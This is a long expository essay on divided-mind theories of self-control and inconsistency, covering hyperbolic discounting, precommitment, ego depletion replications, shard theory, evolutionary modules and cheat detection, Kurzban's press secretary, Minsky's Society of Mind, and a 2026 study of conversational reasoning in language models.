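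Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, compared rats whose lever press settled one reward with rats whose press settled the next three. The rats were more patient when they chose three rewards at a time, as the hyperbolic formula predicts. This supports the arithmetic behind personal rules, but the experimenters grouped the choices for the rats. There is weaker support for the idea that people group choices themselves by treating each as a precedent. Ainslie cites a game in which players who believed that a partner had suddenly turned selfish changed their own behaviour more than those who believed that a partner had turned cooperative. The game tested trust between two people, while the theory is about a single person, whose trust in themselves might likewise be easier to lose than to regain.

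In the best-known test of precommitment in people, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 current or former customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so under the standard economic model nobody should have wanted it, yet 28 per cent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group. Women who had said in a survey that they were impatient about immediate rewards but patient about distant ones were more likely to accept, which links demand for the account to the preference reversals it is meant to prevent.

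Some customers may have wanted to protect the money from relatives instead of from themselves. People also don't always choose their commitments well. In a later Philippine experiment by Anett John, savers set their own penalty for missing a payment, and 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted. The best-supported explanation is that they had set the penalty too low, which would mean that the planner often misjudged the doer.

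### Cake and the willpower muscle

Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) asked people to memorise a two-digit or seven-digit number, walk to another room, and choose a snack on the way. About 60 per cent of those memorising seven digits picked chocolate cake over fruit salad, compared with about 40 per cent of those memorising two. Fudenberg and Levine take this as evidence that the cost of self-control rises faster and faster as a person's mind gets busier. But the result may not involve resisting temptation. As with the syllogisms about cigarettes and millionaires, a single process would produce the same result if the case for fruit takes longer to work out than the appeal of cake.

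A separate claim is that self-control runs out with use. Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998) sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and told some of them to eat only radishes. The radish eaters then gave up on an impossible puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who could eat the biscuits persisted for about 19. Psychologists called the effect ego depletion, and a 2010 review of nearly 200 experiments estimated its size at 0.62 standard deviations, which would be fairly large if accurate.

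The depletion effect nearly vanished when many laboratories tested it together under a plan fixed in advance. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. In 2021, 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found 0.06. The tasks may have been too mild to tire anyone, and people surely do get tired after a long day. But the short exercises that made the theory famous can no longer support it, and they were the most direct evidence for a resource like the one Fudenberg and Levine added in 2012. The cake experiment tests what happens when people do two things at once, so these failures don't count against it.

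### One valuation system or two

By 1988 Shefrin and Thaler were suggesting that the planner might be the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the doer the limbic system, older structures involved in emotion. Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) seemed to confirm this when they scanned people choosing between a smaller gift voucher sooner and a larger one later. Several areas linked to reward and emotion were more active when one of the vouchers was available the same day. Areas at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex were active whatever the delay, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait.

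Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) noticed that an immediate reward is usually more attractive, so the "impulsive" areas might just be responding to value. They offered people $20 now or a larger sum after delays of up to six months, and used each person's choices to work out how fast the later sums lost value for that person. If those areas belonged to an impatient doer, their activity should have fallen with delay faster than the person's own valuations did. It fell at about the same rate as the valuations, in both patient and impatient people.

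This is strong evidence against an impatient doer in those areas. Separate systems elsewhere in the brain may still feed into a common valuation. Ainslie's account holds whether or not such systems exist, because he argues that if two centres can move the same pair of hands, whatever settles their competition is in effect a single reward centre. His single market is therefore hard to refute with brain scans, since any arbitration between centres would count as one.

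### How strong the bias is

Pigeons reliably reverse their preferences, but people's reversals vary a lot. Ainslie and Monterosso cite an experiment in which more than 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one as both moved further into the future. But Kable and Glimcher reported in 2010 that people could be just as impatient when the soonest reward was 60 days away as when it was immediate. This contradicts the simple hyperbolic model, in which every delay is measured from the present.

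Present bias is probably real but modest. Two reviews published in 2021 pooled estimates of *β*, which is 1 for someone with no special preference for the present. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food or avoiding tedious work. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results raised the overall figure to 0.87. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer covered only experiments in which people divide a budget between dates, and found an average just below 1.

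Money may be a poor test of present bias. As Fudenberg and Levine note, people don't consume money itself, so it isn't clear why a payment today should tempt a self that cares only about today's enjoyment. Even a modest bias can change the decision when a choice is close. In the example of 10 now or 12 later, someone with *β* at 0.87 values waiting at 0.87 × 11.4 = 9.9 and so narrowly prefers the 10.

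### Time inconsistency without a discount curve

Pope and Turner attribute changes of mind over time to context instead of delay, and they call their explanation incomplete. It works well for the shopper and the sweets, because what the shopper sees changes. It has more trouble with someone who prefers $50 in three months to $100 two years after that, but would wait for the $100 if both were several years further off. This person can make both choices in the same surroundings, with nothing tempting in view. A shard theorist can reply that the thought of money in three months is a context too, and is more like the thoughts that earlier rewards strengthened than the thought of money in four years is. But this reply, unlike the hyperbola, doesn't specify how fast the shard's influence should fall with delay.

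Ainslie also argues against explaining temptation by cues, and his argument applies to shards. Cues precede nearly every reward, including the sensible ones. If the sight of dessert regularly makes someone want it more, they should learn to expect this. Ainslie argues that they would then value dessert more highly all along, even from a distance, so their desire would no longer surge when they saw it.

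Shard theory can explain, as the older cue theories could not, how a shopper plans around a desire they don't yet feel. Their world model can predict that they will want sweets at the shelf without making them want sweets now. The shards already active can then lead the shopper to plan around the coming desire, much as they would plan around a greedy friend's. In Ainslie's view, the future pleasure of the sweets already counts for something at the door, though less than the pleasures of good health. The two accounts therefore disagree about why someone who has never tried heroin turns down a free dose. Ainslie has to say that the person expects a larger reward from refusing. For Pope and Turner, no reward has ever built a heroin shard in this person, so no shard favors taking the drug, and refusing it may take no self-control.

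## Evolved modules as an explanation of inconsistency and hypocrisy

Ainslie's interests and Pope and Turner's shards both form when rewards strengthen them. Evolutionary psychologists think that many parts of the mind, which they call modules, develop in much the same way in nearly everyone because natural selection favoured the genes that help to build them. Some of these psychologists use modules to explain a kind of inconsistency that has little to do with delay, such as the hypocrisy of someone who condemns cheating and cheats on the same afternoon.

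### Two meanings of "module"

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the word "module" popular in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal, even to someone who has measured them, because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Fodor concluded that vision can't use everything a person knows, and called a system with this limit encapsulated. Fodor's modules are mainly input systems, which handle perception and language and tend to be fast and automatic. They supply information to central systems, which do the thinking and can draw on anything the person knows.

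Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and others extended modules to thinking as well, a view known as massive modularity. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define a module by its function, and don't require it to be encapsulated or automatic. An internet search engine is specialised in this sense even though it has access to the whole internet. The evolutionary argument for massive modularity runs roughly as follows:

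1. Our ancestors faced many different problems that affected their survival and reproduction, such as choosing food, recognising relatives and trading favours.
2. A mechanism specialised for one problem usually solves it better than a general mechanism would.
3. Natural selection favours inherited differences that solve such problems better.
4. The human mind therefore probably consists of many specialised mechanisms.

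The second premise is the most doubtful. Barrett and Kurzban support it by pointing out that any set of facts allows endless inferences, and that a specialised mechanism can ignore most of them because it has information about its problem built in. But a general learner can pick up such information in childhood, and may cope better when conditions change. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, adds that we can't infer from the theory of natural selection how narrow a mechanism's inputs must be. Many intelligence researchers believe in a general ability that contributes to many tasks, and evolution could have produced that too.

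Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, blame the long dispute over modules on a confusion between levels of description. When Fodor describes vision as cut off from what the person knows, he assumes a central "you" who knows things. Evolutionary psychologists describe only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and many such mechanisms together produce the "you". Critics found massive modularity absurd because a mind made entirely of Fodor's sealed-off modules would have nothing to connect them. Pietraszewski and Wertz think massive modularity is "boringly axiomatic" if a module is just a mechanism with an evolved function.

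Egeland replies that people on both sides usually mean something more specific by "module", a mechanism that handles only a narrow range of information, and that only evidence can show whether the whole mind consists of such mechanisms. This seems right, because even a mind with one general learner and a few reflexes would have parts with evolved functions. The axiomatic version of massive modularity therefore can't explain hypocrisy or any other particular behaviour.

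### Looking for cheats

The best-known evidence for a specialised module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show X, T, 5 and 8, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are told the rule that any card with an X has a 5 on the other side, and are asked which cards they must turn over to see whether any card breaks it. The answer is X and 8, because only a card with an X and a number other than 5 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, often by choosing X and 5.

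They do much better with some rules about people. In a 1989 study, Cosmides told students about an imaginary tribe in which a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. When the story presented cassava as a privilege that a man had to earn, about three-quarters correctly checked the men eating cassava and the men without tattoos. When the rule only described who ate what, only about a fifth did. Cosmides also reversed the rule to say that a man with a tattoo eats cassava root. An untattooed man who eats cassava doesn't break the reversed rule, but most students given the privilege story still checked for such men.

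Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug found that people can check the same rule differently depending on whose side they take. As Barrett and Kurzban describe it, the rule is that anyone who has worked for 15 years receives a pension. People who imagine being a worker look for long-serving employees without a pension. People who imagine being the employer look for pensioners who didn't work long enough, although those pensioners don't break the rule as stated.

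Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats, meaning those who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. Trading favours helps people only if they can avoid partners who never return them, so there was evolutionary pressure for such a mechanism.

Sperber supported massive modularity but rejected this explanation. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people in Wason's task hardly reason about the rule. They interpret it like any other remark, drawing the conclusions that seem most useful for the least effort, and then stop. "If there is an X, there is a 5" brings to mind cards with an X and a 5, so people turn those over. A rule about privileges brings to mind someone who breaks it. To test this, the researchers told participants about a machine that had been printing the wrong letter behind a certain number and that someone claimed to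 have repaired. More than half now chose the right cards, although nobody in the story could cheat anyone.

So people can solve the puzzle without a cheat detector, but they might still have one. Cosmides, Clark Barrett and Tooby reported in 2010 that people were worse at finding violations that were accidental or brought the violator no benefit, as one would expect if the mechanism detects cheats rather than all violations. More direct evidence comes from R.M., a patient with brain damage who solved 70 per cent of problems about safety precautions but only 39 per cent of problems about social exchange. Other people do about equally well on both. The case resembles the injuries that remove either habits or goals in rats, but R.M. is a single patient with widespread damage. Even a brain area devoted to social exchange might have become specialised through learning.

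### Kurzban's press secretary

Robert Kurzban applied massive modularity to hypocrisy in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010). If different modules evolved for different jobs, they need to share information only where sharing helped our ancestors. One module may hold the information that an act is wrong while another holds the information that it would be profitable, and nothing in the mind has to reconcile the two. On this view, a politician who campaigns against adultery while having an affair is much like someone who knows the Müller-Lyer lines are equal but sees them as unequal.

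Kurzban compares the modules that control speech to a government's press secretary, who presents the government in a good light and may do this better without knowing everything it has done. Similarly, a person who sincerely believes a flattering explanation will probably defend it more convincingly than a liar would. The idea resembles Gazzaniga's left-hemisphere interpreter, except that Kurzban thinks the explanations evolved to persuade other people, not merely to make sense of behaviour.

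Kurzban's press secretary comparison explains why inconsistency is often convenient. If people's explanations of their own behavior were just careless, they would blame themselves unfairly about as often as they excused themselves. But the comparison doesn't explain how simpler processes could do the press secretary's job. It also leaves theorists free to decide after the fact that two modules had no reason to communicate.

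### Coins that nearly always land the right way

Daniel Batson and colleagues studied hypocrisy in experiments that they began publishing in 1997. Each participant had to assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The experimenters said the stranger would think chance had decided. They suggested that tossing a coin would be fair, supplied a coin, and left the participant alone.

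About half of the participants tossed the coin. Nearly nine in ten of those who did gave themselves the better task, although a fair coin would have given it to only about half. If half won honestly, close to four in five of the others must have ignored or reinterpreted the result. They still rated their decision as more moral than people who hadn't tossed the coin rated theirs. Labelling the sides of the coin made little difference, but when participants sat in front of a mirror, those who tossed it took the better task only about half the time.

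Kurzban's theory fits these results, since the toss gives people a respectable story to tell if anyone asks. But the results don't require separate modules. Someone who wants the raffle tickets and also wants to feel fair can toss the coin, accept a win, and look for a reason to toss again after a loss. The mirror might make that reason harder to believe. Shard theory offers another explanation. Looking fair and winning prizes have each been rewarded in the past, and the mirror is a context that strengthens the concern with fairness.

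In a 2008 study, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno let people choose between a short, easy task and a long, tedious one, leaving the other for someone else. Nearly everyone took the easy task, and they judged this fairer than other participants did after watching a stranger do the same thing. When people had to remember a string of digits while judging, they rated their own behaviour as harshly as the stranger's.

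Valdesolo and DeSteno inferred that people immediately sense that they acted unfairly, and that it takes effort to explain this away. This counts against the idea that the press secretary never receives the bad news, but it doesn't show whether the excuse comes from a module. DeSteno and other colleagues had argued in 2002 that judgements about jealousy can't come from an evolved module, because they change when people have to remember digits at the same time. Barrett and Kurzban replied that specialised mechanisms can share working memory. People who are busy counting passes in a ball game often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit, but this doesn't show that vision didn't evolve. By the same reasoning, the effect of remembering digits in the hypocrisy study is consistent with either a module for excuses or a general process that needs time to think of them.

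### Fodor's second attack

Fodor never accepted massive modularity, and argued against it in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). One of his objections was that people often look for the best overall explanation of what they know, which no specialised mechanism seems able to do because any fact might turn out to be relevant. Barrett and Kurzban answer that a mechanism can have access to a lot of information and still process it in a specialised way, but this doesn't explain how the mechanism would find the relevant facts.

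Fodor also asked how a cheat detector would receive the right inputs. He argued that something has to recognise that a situation is a social exchange, and that it must be able to consider situations that aren't. It would therefore be less specialised than the detector, and the same question would arise about its inputs. Barrett and Kurzban reply by comparing modules to enzymes. Many enzymes float among the same molecules, and each binds only to those that fit it, so nothing has to sort the molecules first.

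This deals with sorting but leaves the harder part of Fodor's question unanswered. Being cheated has no characteristic look or sound that a module could detect in the way an enzyme fits a molecule's shape. A friend who seems not to have repaid a loan may have cheated, forgotten, or sent a bank transfer that hasn't arrived yet, and telling these apart takes a lot of learned knowledge about loans, friends and banks.

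### How genes could reach a learned idea

Shard theorists have a similar objection to inborn modules. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner starts with programmers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but before training nobody knows where in its network the concept will be or what form it will take, so the programmers can't write code in advance that looks it up. Turner argues that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that becomes active when, and only when, someone thinks about death, because that concept won't form at a predictable place in the brain.

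According to Turner, genes also can't detect whether a person thinks someone is scamming them. This directly contradicts the theory of an inborn cheat detector, at least if the detector responds to the idea of being cheated. But genes can use information from the senses, since the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. An inborn circuit could, for example, release reward in response to a cute face.

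Turner doubts that genes connect concern for others to the idea of a person by relying on that idea forming in roughly the same part of most people's brains. Turner argues that the brains of people blind from birth have a very different layout, so they should lack concern for others if it depended on such a connection, and they don't. Turner put the chance that genes detect several interesting mental events at under 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3.

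Several readers thought this was too confident. One gave the example of newly hatched chicks, which follow almost any large thing that moves nearby, even a human. It is normally a parent, which the chick soon learns to recognise, so a crude inborn circuit leads to a much more precise learned idea. Turner accepts examples like this because they start from the senses, but can't think of a sight or sound that would reliably indicate that someone is being cheated.

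Another reader suggested that genes work through older systems that regulate the body. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear, and the newer parts of the brain learn to predict and avoid that state. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked what evidence showed that genes influence abstract ideas this way. If they do, a cheat detector could begin as a crude alarm and become accurate through experience, which would make it partly a module and partly a shard.

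### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Nearly every psychological trait that researchers can measure reliably is partly heritable, including political, religious and moral values. A 2015 review of twin studies covering 17,804 traits of all kinds found an average heritability of 0.49.

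Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. The simplest estimate doubles the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. If political views correlate at 0.60 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins, the estimate is 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40. This doesn't mean that genes produce 40 per cent of any one person's politics, and it doesn't show how genes affect political views.

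The replies to Miller depend on this last point. Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and said that shard theory is about how genes produce that variation. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution is very unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. Genes might affect how fast certain brain regions learn or how their cells first connect. They can also change what the inborn reward circuits respond to. In an even less direct example on Miller's page, a reader suggested that playing basketball may be heritable mostly because height is.

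Miller also pointed out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and thought shard theory implied that genes should matter less as experience accumulates. Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain influenced shard theory, expected heritability to rise with age. Suppose a girl has inborn rewards that would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but grows up without hearing any. As an adult she meets more people and reads more books, so she is more likely to come across the ideas that suit her.

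These replies answer the charge that shard theory can't accommodate heritable values. They also mean that heritability hardly tests the theory, since Pope thinks shard theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. Miller also objects that Turner's argument would imply that genes can't build a spine or a retina. This seems mistaken, because a spine develops in a predictable place, while an idea learned at age six may not.

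### Evidence that could separate the two views

Miller argued that animals reliably evolve to deal with predators, mates and relatives, so the details of brain development can't be much of an obstacle. Turner replied with a hypothetical example in which adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, though it has no distinctive look or feel. If genes can't access that learned concept, evolution may never produce an inborn fear of the undercurrent. Biologists would still see that frogs have many other useful fears, and probably wouldn't notice that this one was missing.

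A widespread ability isn't decisive evidence of an inborn module either. In 2002 Lawrence Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides reported that Shiwiar villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon detected cheats about as well as American students. But children everywhere share things and sometimes get less than they were promised, so they could all learn the same skill. Perception can also be automatic without being inborn. The Müller-Lyer illusion, Fodor's favourite example of a module, may depend on what people grow up looking at. A reader of Turner's essay quoted a study from the 1960s in which American students needed one of the lines to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion.

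Another reader proposed looking for genes with isolated effects. If a genetic difference changed only how people thought about seeking power, that would suggest genes have precise control over that idea. If genes work through reward circuits and learning speeds, they should usually affect many values at once. This is a better test than heritability, although it would be hard to show that a gene had no other effects.

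Experimenters could also train artificial agents in a simulated world where they live by trade, with simple rewards for goods and no built-in concept of cheating. They could then compare how well the agents detect cheats and other exceptions to rules, after equal practice with both. If the agents were much better at detecting cheats, as people seem to be, rewards from trade would be enough to explain the human result. If agents of many designs showed no such difference, an inborn mechanism in people would become more plausible.

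## Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also thought that the mind consists of many specialised mechanisms, but he came to this view by helping to build a robot. In the late 1960s, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT gave a computer a camera and a mechanical hand, and programmed it to look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how they found that no single method was enough. For example, the robot could rarely work out an object's shape from the camera image alone, and also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. The project took several years and hundreds of small programs.

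Most AI researchers expected to build a problem solver differently. Allen Newell had written in 1962 that it should be "a single personality" that wanders over a problem like an explorer. Minsky and Papert drafted a book about their alternative in the mid-1970s but abandoned it because they thought the ideas were not mature enough. Minsky continued working on the theory alone.

### Agents and agencies

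In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky tries to explain a mind by parts that have no minds of their own. He calls a part an agent if it is simple enough to understand by itself, and calls a group of agents an agency when he is interested in what the group can do as a whole. (In reinforcement learning, by contrast, "agent" means the whole learner.)

Minsky's main example is a child building a tower. An agency called Builder starts the tower, adds blocks, and decides when the tower is high enough. To add a block, it activates agents that find one, get it, and put it on top, and these activate others that move the arm and close the hand. Dividing a task among simpler agents in this way is the remedy Dennett recommended for the homunculus problem. But Minsky points out that the agent that finds blocks must not pick one that is holding up the tower, and would have to "understand" the scene to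 avoid this. Such understanding is much harder to divide into mindless steps than closing a hand.

### Building, wrecking and going to lunch

Suppose the child built a good tower yesterday. According to section *8.1 K-Lines* of the book, the child's mind then formed a K-line, a wirelike structure attached to whichever agents were active. Activating the K-line today switches those agents on again and restores a similar state of mind. Kenneth Haase, an MIT student, compared this to smearing red paint on your hands before you repair a bicycle. Every tool you use ends up with red marks, so next time you can pick up the red ones. In *§8-1. Resourcefulness*, a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) adds that a new problem may activate several K-lines at once. Some of their agents will conflict and suppress each other, which leaves the person in a partly new state of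 mind.

K-lines are a lot like shards, since both preserve what was going on in the mind before a success and bring it back in similar situations. But a shard grows stronger or weaker with each reward or penalty, while a K-line is more like a snapshot of one occasion.

Most children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Eventually Wrecker is ready to smash the tower while Builder is ready to make it taller. Both serve an agent called Play-with-Blocks, which serves Play, and Play competes with Eat and Sleep. In section *3.1 Conflict*, Minsky assumes that a long dispute between agents weakens the agent above them. Play-with-Blocks becomes less able to hold off Play-with-Dolls, then Play weakens, and the child may go off to eat.

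Minsky calls this the principle of non-compromise, but he and Singh describe it differently. In the wording that MIT's *Glossary of Terms* takes from the book, agents that can't settle an internal conflict lose control to their competitors. Minsky's advice in the book's own *Glossary and Bibliography* is that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and give control to an independent one. In Singh's account, a manager in the mind treats the conflict as a sign that it should reformulate the problem, and brings in a third agent with a different point of view. The book gives some support for Singh's account, since Minsky invokes non-compromise in *Papert's Principle* as a reason to "look for help from other agencies".

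If Eat simply takes over, the dispute over how high the tower should be remains unresolved and may resume when Eat finishes. In Singh's version, a third agent might suggest building a second tower to smash. That is a better outcome, but it requires a way to select the right third agent, which is much harder than detecting that a dispute has gone on too long.

Minsky also objected to letting the highest bidder take control, as in Ainslie's market or the lamprey's brain. In section *16.4 Cross-Exclusion*, he imagines an animal that is very hungry and almost as thirsty. It walks north to find food and takes one bite, which makes thirst the more urgent need. It then walks all the way south to a lake, takes one sip, and turns back for food. The animal spends its life walking and gets hungrier and thirstier.

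His solution is cross-exclusion, in which each competing agent inhibits the others. Suppose hunger starts at 10 and thirst at 9, and each step reduces each one by half of the other's strength. They fall to 5.5 and 4, then to 3.5 and 1.25, and at the next step thirst drops to zero. Hunger stays in control until a strong outside influence changes the situation, so one bite no longer sends the animal south. Shard theorists can solve the problem differently, because their shards bid for plans. An animal with a good world model could foresee the extra walking and choose a plan to eat its fill before leaving.

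Cross-exclusion makes the child's behaviour harder to predict. If Builder and Wrecker inhibit each other, one should win quickly, before their dispute weakens Play. Otherwise, the dispute may weaken Play enough that the child leaves for lunch. Minsky suggests that cross-exclusion could operate where competing agents lie close together in the brain, but we can't tell from this whether Builder and Wrecker are close together.

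Other agents prevent mistakes. If the child reaches for a block at the bottom of the tower, a suppressor can stop the hand just before it closes. A censor acts earlier, so the child never considers that block. Minsky took the idea of censors from Freud, but his censors only block thoughts that have led to trouble before. In section *27.3 Censors*, he explains that they can't act as early as one might like because they would have too many states of mind to recognise. If each state could be reached from three others, a censor acting ten steps before an unwanted state might have to recognise 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states.

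Minsky suspected that censors make up a large part of the mind. This is hard to check, because people can't easily notice the thoughts they don't have, and Minsky concedes in *Negative Expertise* (1994) that knowledge of what not to do never appears in behaviour.

Finally, suppose the child keeps putting the same wobbly block on top, and it keeps falling. Minsky divides the mind into an A-brain, which deals with the outside world, and a B-brain, which is connected only to the A-brain. The B-brain only has to detect that the A-brain is repeating itself and make it try something else, which requires no knowledge of towers. It can also reinforce the A-brain's learning when things go well. This is one of Minsky's better answers to the homunculus problem, because detecting repetition is simple. However, some of the other jobs he gives the B-brain are harder, such as judging whether the A-brain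 is making things worse.

### How the agents and their goals form

Minsky's account of formation begins with protospecialists, inborn agencies for basic needs such as water, warmth and safety. Section *16.3 Mental Proto-Specialists* explains that they have different goals but share one body, and that they also benefit from sharing knowledge, because an animal has to get around obstacles whether it is looking for food or water.

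In section *16.6 Motivation*, Minsky considers giving each specialist a separate memory that records only what the animal learns while that specialist is active. A hungry animal would then do only what it had learned to do when hungry. This closely resembles a set of shards whose contexts are hunger and thirst. Minsky thought it too extravagant, because most goals require the same knowledge about the world, though he expected a shared memory to cause problems too. In Pope and Turner's account, the influences on decisions depend on context but all draw on one world model.

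Minsky attributes abilities that nearly everyone develops, such as walking and language, to what he calls predestined learning. As Singh explains it, people learn these abilities, but constraints in the brain and the surroundings more or less guarantee the result. This is a sensible position between evolved modules and general learning, but it cannot predict which abilities everyone will learn without a list of the constraints.

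Minsky's most original proposal is that children learn which goals to want from the people they are attached to. Section *17.2 Attachment-Learning* says that a child scolded by a stranger while pursuing a goal becomes frightened and learns not to pursue it in that kind of situation, while a child scolded by a parent feels ashamed and learns not to want the goal at all. Praise from a parent similarly makes a goal seem more worth pursuing. Ordinary success and failure only change the methods a child uses. In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky calls the people who have this effect on goals "imprimers", and the *Summary* of its second chapter says that older children form mental models of them, so the parent no longer has to be in the room. These models play much the same role as Freud's superego.

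Goals can also develop from other goals. A child who wants to please someone may start to pursue knowledge or wealth to do so, and these broader aims can later serve quite different purposes, even harming that same person.

Shard theorists don't need a special mechanism for learning from parents, because a parent's smile can reinforce thoughts about what to aim for as well as thoughts about how to get it. An experiment could help decide between the two accounts. Suppose a stranger and a parent each scold a child for playing with a toy, and upset the child equally. Minsky's theory predicts that the child will still play with the toy when alone if the stranger did the scolding, but will have lost interest in it if the parent did. The strength of the penalty can't explain such a difference. Minsky offered the two scenes as a conjecture, without data.

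Minsky also thought that growing up depends less on acquiring new skills than on learning to manage old ones, an idea he called Papert's principle. In the psychologist Jean Piaget's experiments, young children who watch water poured from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one often say there is now more of it. Minsky supposes that such a child has one agent that responds to height and another to thinness. An older child has the same two agents, plus a new manager that gives no answer when the water looks both taller and thinner. The decision then passes to agents that use other evidence, such as the fact that nobody added water. In shard theory, too, new learning can change which influences prevail, but Pope and Turner say less about how a mind acquires managers.

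### Why frowning doesn't fill a cup

Credit assignment, which is central to shard theory, is also important in *The Emotion Machine*. In the 2005 draft, a child called Carol learns to fill a cup with a spoon after trying a fork. Minsky asks why she doesn't also learn that frowning helps, if she happened to be frowning when she succeeded. Simple reinforcement could correct such a mistake over many attempts, since she won't frown every time. But people often learn from a single success, and Minsky thought they could do this only by reflecting on which of their thoughts had helped.

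He illustrates this with chess. Remembering the moves of a winning game helps little, because the same positions will probably never come up again. A player gains more by working out which strategy led to the winning position, and more still by working out how they came to choose that strategy. Minsky cites Newell's doubt that "win, lose or draw" contains enough information to learn from. Newell thought a program should also learn from whether it achieved each of its subgoals.

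Minsky adds that people sometimes realise why something worked only hours or days later. This is relevant to Udell's puzzle about how people recognise old mistakes without any fresh penalty. If reflection can assign credit, the inborn reward circuits don't have to understand the mistake. But this doesn't explain how a person learns to reflect well. An imaginary student in Minsky's chapter complains that assigning credit to a strategy, then to whatever produced the strategy, would never end, and Minsky agrees that there is no clear limit. A shard theorist could say that rewards strengthen useful habits of reflection like any other habits of thought, which would at least give the process a starting point.

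### Few implementations

*The Society of Mind* was very popular, but Singh, who worked at MIT and wrote with Minsky, reports that there had been "few attempts to implement very much of the theory". One reason was that Minsky had presented the theory in fragments and at several levels of detail, with the more mechanical parts scattered through the book. Minsky admitted in its glossary that nobody had simulated the theories, partly because he had not specified them clearly enough and partly because older computers were too small and slow.

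Researchers did build some of the pieces. Pattie Maes wrote a planning system inspired by the book. Robert Hearn used other elements of the theory to control a simulated robot, then made a programming language based on K-lines. (Rodney Brooks's robots also ran on networks of simple elements.) K-lines had a more lasting influence on a method called derivational analogy, in which a program solves a problem, stores the whole search, including the failed attempts, and reuses it on similar problems.

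Singh contrasts this record with that of Soar, a theory of the mind based on a few general mechanisms. Soar's developers implemented it repeatedly, so they could see what the mechanisms did when they ran together. Minsky's theory needed such tests even more, because its main claim is that many mindless agents can produce intelligence if they interact in the right ways. The book makes this claim plausible, but it doesn't describe the interactions precisely enough to test them.

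### Uniform networks and societies of thought

In 1994 Minsky had little hope that "large, uniform neural networks" would learn to do everything a mind needs. He feared such a network would form too many connections and become too unstable to function. He thought engineers would have to design separate, insulated agencies from the start. He had been more open to networks in the book, where section *20.9 Distributed Memory* suggests that one new type of network might provide a memory that works like K-lines.

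Minsky was wrong about the need to design the agencies by hand. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that learn in training to write, program and prove theorems. Their success also weakens the lesson he drew from the robot. No single method had worked well on the blocks, but general learning methods work on a much wider range of tasks when the network and its training are large enough. A trained network may still contain many specialised parts, but they would form through learning, as shards are supposed to.

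In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite Minsky and report what looks like a society inside reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base networks. They then used another language model to detect signs of conversation in the written reasoning. After allowing for the length of the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective. QwQ-32B's was 29 points more likely than its counterpart's to contain conflicting views set against each other.

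The judging model also divided the reasoning into separate voices. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, the judge identified seven voices in its reasoning, including one that proposed new wordings and another that objected when a wording changed the meaning. To check the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that the judge can tell different people apart, but not that DeepSeek-R1 contains seven separate parts, since one writer can raise an objection and answer it.

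In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether the conversational style makes a difference. In a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature of its internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, where one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. The feature therefore affects reasoning, and more than randomly chosen conversational features do. But strengthening it also made the model check its work and backtrack more often. Expressing surprise may simply prompt the model to look for mistakes, which is closer to what the B-brain does than to a debate.

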